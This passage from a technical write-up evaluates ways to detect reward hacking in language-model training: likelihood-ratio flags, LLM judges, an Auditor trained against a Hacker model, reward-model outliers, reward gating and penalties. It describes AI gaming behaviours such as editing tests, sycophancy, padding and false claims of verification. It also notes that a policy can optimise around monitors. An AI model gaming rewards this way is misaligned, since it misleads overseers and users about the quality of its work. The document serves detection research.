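Recent comparisons of detectors often leave out the reference model's likelihood, even as a baseline. For example, *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* compares its method with a language model that reads the policy's reasoning and with a method that cuts the reasoning short. Its method uses gradients of the response's log-likelihood under the trained model, so adding the log-ratio would have required only one more pass, through the frozen reference model.

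*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also omits the flag, though it compares its own detector with many others, including classifiers trained on the code and a language model prompted to judge it. The HACKTRACE detector combines features of the finished files with the internal states of the model as it writes, and it reached an average AUC of 0.997 on 239 programming problems. The paper computes the AUC separately for each problem, so the detector couldn't gain by recognising which problems are easy to exploit. A test of the flag should do the same, because surprisal also varies greatly between prompts.

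The flag would probably work poorly on the tasks in a released dataset of 173,561 labelled attempts by Qwen3-8B. The model took a shortcut, such as editing the tests, in about 20% of the attempts. If training on the same tasks raised this to 100% and changed nothing else, each shortcut would become five times as likely, which is a log-ratio of only 1.6 nats.

Asking a language model whether a response is reward hacking is a strong baseline. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six models this question about 5,021 responses from six public datasets. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached an AUROC of 0.962 without any special training. It and three other strong models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of multi-turn tool use.

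Such a detector's score depends on the comparison group. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.960 in the same test. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, gave it the harder task of telling attempted exploits from honest failures whose visible scores exceeded their real progress by the same amount. Its AUC was 0.80 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93), and it flagged one of 35 honest failures. An 8-billion-parameter monitor had an AUC of 0.64.

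The drop from 0.960 to 0.80 is only suggestive, because there were just 14 exploits and the tasks differ in other ways. Honest failures also aren't the same as improved responses. Still, we should expect such a drop when the negative examples resemble exploits in the feature the detector relies on. For the flag, those examples are good responses with low likelihood under the reference model.

### Why the rates have to come from labels

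No amount of data from training can fill this gap without some labels. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for training in which a program accepts or rejects each response, and never rejects a correct one but sometimes accepts a wrong one. Training depends only on the program's verdicts, so the same program leads to the same distribution of responses, probabilities and gradients whether every accepted response is correct or some are wrong. Any monitor that uses only these data will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases.

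The same argument applies to single responses. For any accepted response, there is an assignment of correct and wrong answers under which the monitor is wrong at least half the time, even if its inputs include the fact that some errors exist. The log-ratio is calculated from the policy and its starting point, which are both in the training record, so the proof should cover it too, though this is an inference because Moya and colleagues don't discuss the flag.

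The proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible assignment, but exploits may still usually be less probable than good answers in practice. The flag relies on this tendency, and testing whether it holds for a given policy and reward requires labelled responses.

Measuring how often the flag marks improvements takes a manageable number of labels. In the worked example, a random sample of about 670 responses would contain 100 improvements, and finding 30 of them flagged rather than 3 would show which of the two cases applies. The same sample would contain only about 13 exploits. If the flag marked eight of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

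## Second checks on a flagged response, and what to do with it

In the worked example, the flag marked 736 of 10,000 responses, and 616 of those were not exploits. That is acceptable for a first filter if a second check can separate the exploits from the other flagged responses. A developer can look at which tokens were improbable, score the response under a stronger model, examine the reward model's internal representation of it, or have another model read it. Researchers have tested the last two checks on hacked responses, while the case for the first two rests on derivations and on experiments done for other purposes.

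### Which tokens were improbable

The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the program that computes it already has each token's share, and highlighting the passages with the largest shares takes almost no extra computation. Suppose two flagged answers to a statistics question each have a log-ratio of 60 nats. In one, 45 of them come from an assurance that the answer is complete and verified, while in the other, 45 come from a step that uses a shortcut the reference model rarely takes. These numbers don't distinguish the two answers, but a reader who looks at the highlighted passages will probably see the difference at once.

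The developer can then delete the passage and score the rest with the reward model. If the reward falls from 4 points to 1.5 and the remaining answer is just as useful, the passage was raising the reward without improving the answer. Someone still has to judge whether the answer is just as useful, because deleting a necessary step would also lower the reward. The regrading in the rubric study was similar, except that the judge disregarded claims of compliance instead of deleting them.

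This check fails when the surprisal is spread thinly across the response, as in a padded answer or one that flatters the user throughout. When an exploit follows a template, the check can also highlight only its opening, so a reader should continue past the highlighted words.

### Likelihood under a stronger model

An answer that is improbable under a weak reference model but probable under a much stronger one may be an improvement. The score for this check is the difference

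$$D(x,y)=\log\pi_{\text{strong}}(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

Suppose two answers both have a surprisal of 500 nats under the reference model, but 430 and 510 nats under the stronger model, so their values of $D$ are 70 and −10. The stronger model might well have written something like the first answer, while the second is unusual for both models.

The probability that one of the reference model's own responses has a $D$ of $c$ nats or more is at most $e^{-c}$, by the same argument that limits large negative log-ratios, so the reference model rarely produces a high $D$ by chance. To treat a high $D$ as evidence of quality, we also have to assume that the stronger model favours good answers over exploits.

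Wu and colleagues' likelihood measurements give the assumption some indirect support. If we treat ProRL as the stronger model and its base model as the reference, DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the problems that only ProRL solved have a $D$ of about 100 nats per 1,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues didn't make the same measurement for exploits, so we don't know whether exploits would score lower.

The check can go wrong in two obvious ways. A good answer can have a low $D$ because the stronger model has a different style, as when GPT-OSS-20B's solutions were twice as surprising as those of an equally accurate model. An exploit can have a high $D$ if the stronger model learned the same bad habit, which is likely if its developers trained it on a similar reward. Comparing $D$ with its values for the policy's other answers to the prompt helps correct for differences in style but not for shared habits.

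The check takes one pass through the stronger model and generates no text. A model with ten times as many parameters needs roughly ten times the compute per token. If the two models divide text into tokens differently, only the response's total log-likelihoods are comparable. A developer with access to a stronger model could also ask it whether the response is an exploit, and there is much more evidence for that approach.

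### Outliers inside the reward model

A reward model converts a response into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and then reduces that list to a single score. *InfoRM* (2024) looks for signs of hacking in the representation. Its reward model is trained with an information bottleneck, which compresses the representation to what predicts preferences. It then groups the policy's responses into clusters and measures how far each cluster is from the nearest SFT response. A sudden rise in the sum of these distances is a warning about the run as a whole.

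Its successor, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, supplies the outlier test for single responses described in the previous section. The distance behind that test is the Mahalanobis distance

$$D_M(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $h$ is the representation of the response, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the representations of SFT responses. It measures distance relative to how much SFT responses vary. For example, a shift of 3 units counts as 1 along an axis where their standard deviation is 3, but as 6 along an independent axis where it is 0.5. In a comparison on one model and dataset, ordinary straight-line distance and cosine distance did not clearly separate the hacked responses, while Mahalanobis distance did.

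The pattern held for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets, but GPT-4 assigned the labels by looking for known kinds of hacking, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. We therefore can't tell whether the method finds exploits that GPT-4 would miss. We also can't tell how many good answers a given threshold would flag, because the main results are plots of distances rather than detection rates.

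A threshold of 0.01 should produce false alarms on 1% of SFT responses, but the true rate may be higher. The method first discards SFT responses outside a high-probability region to make the rest look more like a normal distribution, and the discarded responses might themselves count as outliers.

This check requires a new reward model with the bottleneck, because both papers found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation don't reliably correspond to hacking.

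### A classifier trained against a hacker

Adversarial Reward Auditing, which Beigi and colleagues used to reduce sycophancy and test-gaming, trains two models against a frozen reward model and doesn't need a bottleneck. The first model, the Hacker, starts from the SFT model and learns to earn high proxy reward without being caught. The second, the Auditor, is a classifier that uses the reward model's representation to estimate the probability that a response is genuine.

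The Auditor's genuine examples are the preferred responses in the preference data, which the researchers also checked against measures of task quality. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker. Not all of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are exploits, so the researchers select those that score higher than the preferred response and differ from the rejected response in a different direction than the preferred response does.

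The Auditor reached an AUC of 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for excessive length and 0.84 for gaming code tests. In a separate test, the researchers collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high proxy rewards:

| Average score | Genuine responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The proxy reward doesn't help here, and the Auditor separates genuine responses from the Hacker's better than GPT-4 does. But the genuine responses came from existing preference data, not from a policy that had learned to write better answers. The test therefore doesn't show how the Auditor would treat an unusually good answer, which the flag can mistake for reward hacking. Because the two groups came from different sources, the Auditor may also have partly learned to recognise the Hacker's style.

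An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit doesn't always detect others. Its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 when the researchers trained it on sycophancy and tested it on length, or the reverse, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test involved code. The method also requires access to the reward model's internals, and training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

### Having a model read the response

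A language model acting as a judge needs only the prompt and the response, and Quan and colleagues measured how well several of them detect reward hacking. The small model Qwen3.5-4B had an average AUROC of 0.859 over six datasets without fine-tuning. When it was fine-tuned on five of the datasets and tested on the sixth, its average rose to 0.895, although AUROC rose from 0.745 to 0.984 on one dataset and fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on another. Fine-tuning also made the model much more confident in some of its mistakes.

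A stronger judge is a safer choice than a fine-tuned small one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 0.951 with no training and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean responses, while the weakest judge, GPT-5 Nano, wrongly flagged 35.3%. Quan and colleagues didn't compare the judges with a likelihood score, so their results don't show what the flag would add.

We can estimate that with the worked example. Gemini's accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that it caught about 89% of exploits. Suppose it has the same error rates on the 10,000 invented responses:

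| Procedure | Responses judged | Exploits found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, then judge | 736 | 107 | 14 |
| Judge alone | 10,000 | 178 | 216 |

When the judge checks only flagged responses, 88% of those it marks are exploits, compared with 45% when it checks every response, and it has a fourteenth as many to check. But the flag misses 80 of the 200 exploits, so the judge never checks them. If it's practical to judge every response, it makes more sense to do that and use the likelihood score to decide which marked responses to examine first.

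The estimate of 14 false alarms is probably too low, because flagged good answers are unusual and may be harder to judge. A false-alarm rate of 20% would produce 123 false alarms, and fewer than half the marked responses would be exploits. Judges also miss more exploits in long tasks with tools. Of the judges that Quan and colleagues tested on every dataset, the four best caught a share of exploits 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets of such tasks than on the others.

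Quan and colleagues had a model quote the suspicious parts of a response, then judged only the quotations. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.958 when it chose its own quotations, slightly below the 0.977 it reached with the full text. When GPT-5 Nano chose them, the score dropped to 0.879. Surprisal might select passages better or worse than GPT-5 Nano does, so it's safer to highlight the most improbable passages within the full response than to show the judge only those passages.

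### Sending it to a person

Sending flagged responses to human review is the use of the flag least likely to harm good answers, because a good answer loses nothing unless the reviewer also misjudges it. However, review takes reading time. In the worked example, a reviewer would read about six responses for each exploit found, or about one if a judge with Gemini's error rates had sorted them first.

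Labelers often disagree, as InstructGPT's did, so a difficult response may need several reviewers. If the reward model learned to overrate confident or flattering answers because labelers liked them, reviewers with the same instructions may like them too. It helps to ask reviewers specific questions, such as whether a claim is true or a program solves the problem. If reviewers also read a random sample of unflagged responses, their decisions can help estimate the flag's error rates.

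### Lowering the reward

If training produces too many flagged responses for people to read, a developer could cap the reward of each one, for instance at the average reward of the reference model's answers to the same prompt. This removes any extra reward an exploit gets from the reward model's error, but also any that a flagged improvement earns by being better. In the worked example, the cap would affect 450 of the 1,500 improvements. It can do more harm under GRPO, because training makes a capped improvement less likely if its reward is below its group's average.

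Beigi and colleagues use a gradual version. They multiply the proxy reward by a power of the Auditor's score $A$:

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=2$, a response that the Auditor scores 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one scored 0.2 keeps 4%. This works only if rewards are never negative, since shrinking a negative reward would raise it. At the best settings, genuine responses kept 79% to 82% of their reward on average, and exploits kept 5% to 7%. Larger values of $\gamma$ suppressed more hacking but began to harm genuine responses.

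Gating also changed the ranking of the good answers. The rank correlation between their rewards before and after gating was 0.58 to 0.75, so some of the better answers ended up below worse ones.

The Auditor reportedly misclassifies 4% to 7% of genuine responses and 5% to 9% of exploits. But these figures can't come from the same test as the AUCs above, because for sycophancy they imply an AUC of at least 0.85, and the reported value is 0.82. The AUCs imply higher error rates, which are a more cautious basis for planning.

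None of this tests gating by likelihood. The Auditor's score seems to separate exploits from good answers fairly well. A gate based on surprisal would suppress many more improvements if exploits and good answers overlap in surprisal as much as the worked example assumes.

### Subtracting a likelihood penalty

The flag can also be replaced by a continuous penalty on every response. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) studies penalties of this kind for best-of-$n$ sampling. The KL version chooses the candidate that maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. A rule that always returns one response $y$ has a KL divergence of $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, so the choice becomes

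$$\arg\max_y\;\left[\,r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\right].$$

At $\beta=0.01$, a response with 100 nats more surprisal than another needs a reward at least one point higher to win.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, using 128 candidates per prompt from a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model. They used five proxy reward models and a separate gold reward model, and chose $\beta$ on training prompts from values between 0.0001 and 20. The table shows how often the penalised choice beat the plain best-of-128 choice, with ties counting as half a win.

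| Proxy reward model | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 47.7% | 48.2% | 44.9% |
| SHP-Large | 26.4% | 46.9% | 19.9% |
| SHP-XL | 26.2% | 40.4% | 13.9% |
| PairRM | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 47.4% | 50.0% |

The penalty never helped, and the best $\beta$ was always 0.0001, the smallest value tested. With the two SHP models, the penalised choice did worse than a candidate picked at random on all three datasets. The penalty therefore ruled out many good answers even at its weakest setting.

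The most informative result is for SHP-Large on harmlessness, where a random candidate beat the best-of-128 choice 52.7% of the time, so selecting for proxy reward had made the responses slightly worse. A penalty that removed the exploits should have beaten plain best-of-128 more than half the time, but this one won only 46.9% of comparisons.

Length is a likely reason. Ichihara and colleagues observed that the language model gives shorter responses higher probability, so the penalty favours short answers whether or not they are good. When they instead subtracted $\beta$ divided by the number of tokens, which favours longer answers, the win rate was between 49.9% and 54.8%. A different penalty, on candidates that differ in meaning from the others, had a win rate between 49.0% and 62.2%, with the highest for SHP-Large on harmlessness. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling* had already recommended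 this kind of penalty over KL divergence, partly because KL divergence is sensitive to small differences in wording.

Ichihara and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the likelihood penalty. They show that choosing a whole policy to maximise the KL-penalised reward is the same as maximising the worst-case reward over a set of reward errors in which the proxy can overrate a response by at most $\beta$ times its surprisal. The penalty is therefore an appropriate safeguard if the largest possible errors grow with surprisal. However, when they sampled responses from the policy that maximises this objective, the win rate against plain best-of-128 was between 1.4% and 42.3%. They suggest that the real reward errors may have been outside the assumed set.

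The penalty should work best on exploits that the reference model would almost never write. These tests probably included none, because the reference model wrote every candidate. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using the penalty in best-of-$n$ than against using it in reinforcement learning.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compared a KL penalty with a penalty on Mahalanobis distance in reinforcement learning, using the same reward model for both. GPT-4 compared responses from models trained with each penalty. On helpfulness prompts, the distance penalty won 51% to 62% of comparisons and lost 13% to 17% across the four models. Its advantage was small on harmlessness prompts, where it won 30% to 33% and lost 24% to 28%. This suggests that a likelihood penalty lowers response quality in large part by restricting harmless changes in wording.

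The policy can optimise against any score that a developer subtracts from the reward, for example by moving to exploits that the score doesn't detect.

### Deciding about one flagged response

Suppose a user asks why their sourdough loaf is dense, and the policy's 300-token answer is flagged. All scores here are invented.

| Check | Flagged answer | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 4.1 | 1.5 for the reference model's average answer |
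| Log-ratio | 68 nats | 20 nats for the policy's average answer to this prompt |
| Position of the improbable tokens | 51 of the 68 nats are in two sentences | – |
| Proxy reward without those sentences | 1.7 | 4.1 with them |
| Stronger model's $D$ | 5 nats | 30 nats for the policy's average answer to this prompt |
| Auditor's probability that it is genuine | 0.35 | 0.89 for the average genuine response |
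| Judge's probability of reward hacking | 40% | – |

The two sentences claim that the answer covers every possible cause and that professional bakers have confirmed it. Deleting them removes no advice about bread but lowers the reward by 2.4 points, which is nearly all of the answer's lead over the reference model. This is the strongest evidence of reward hacking in the table. The low $D$ and the Auditor's score also suggest it, though neither would be enough alone, and the judge's result is inconclusive.

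The developer can reasonably cap the reward at 1.7 for now and send the answer to a reviewer with the two sentences highlighted. Multiplying by the Auditor's score with $\gamma=2$ would reduce the reward to 0.5, well below that of an average reference answer, even though the advice is sound. If the reviewer confirms that nobody checked the answer, the developer can search the other responses, including unflagged ones, for similar claims.

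The decision would be different if $D$ were 60 and the 51 nats were in an explanation of how to tell underproofed from overproofed dough. Deleting that explanation would also lower the reward but make the answer less useful. The developer should then leave the reward at 4.1 and have someone who bakes check the explanation.
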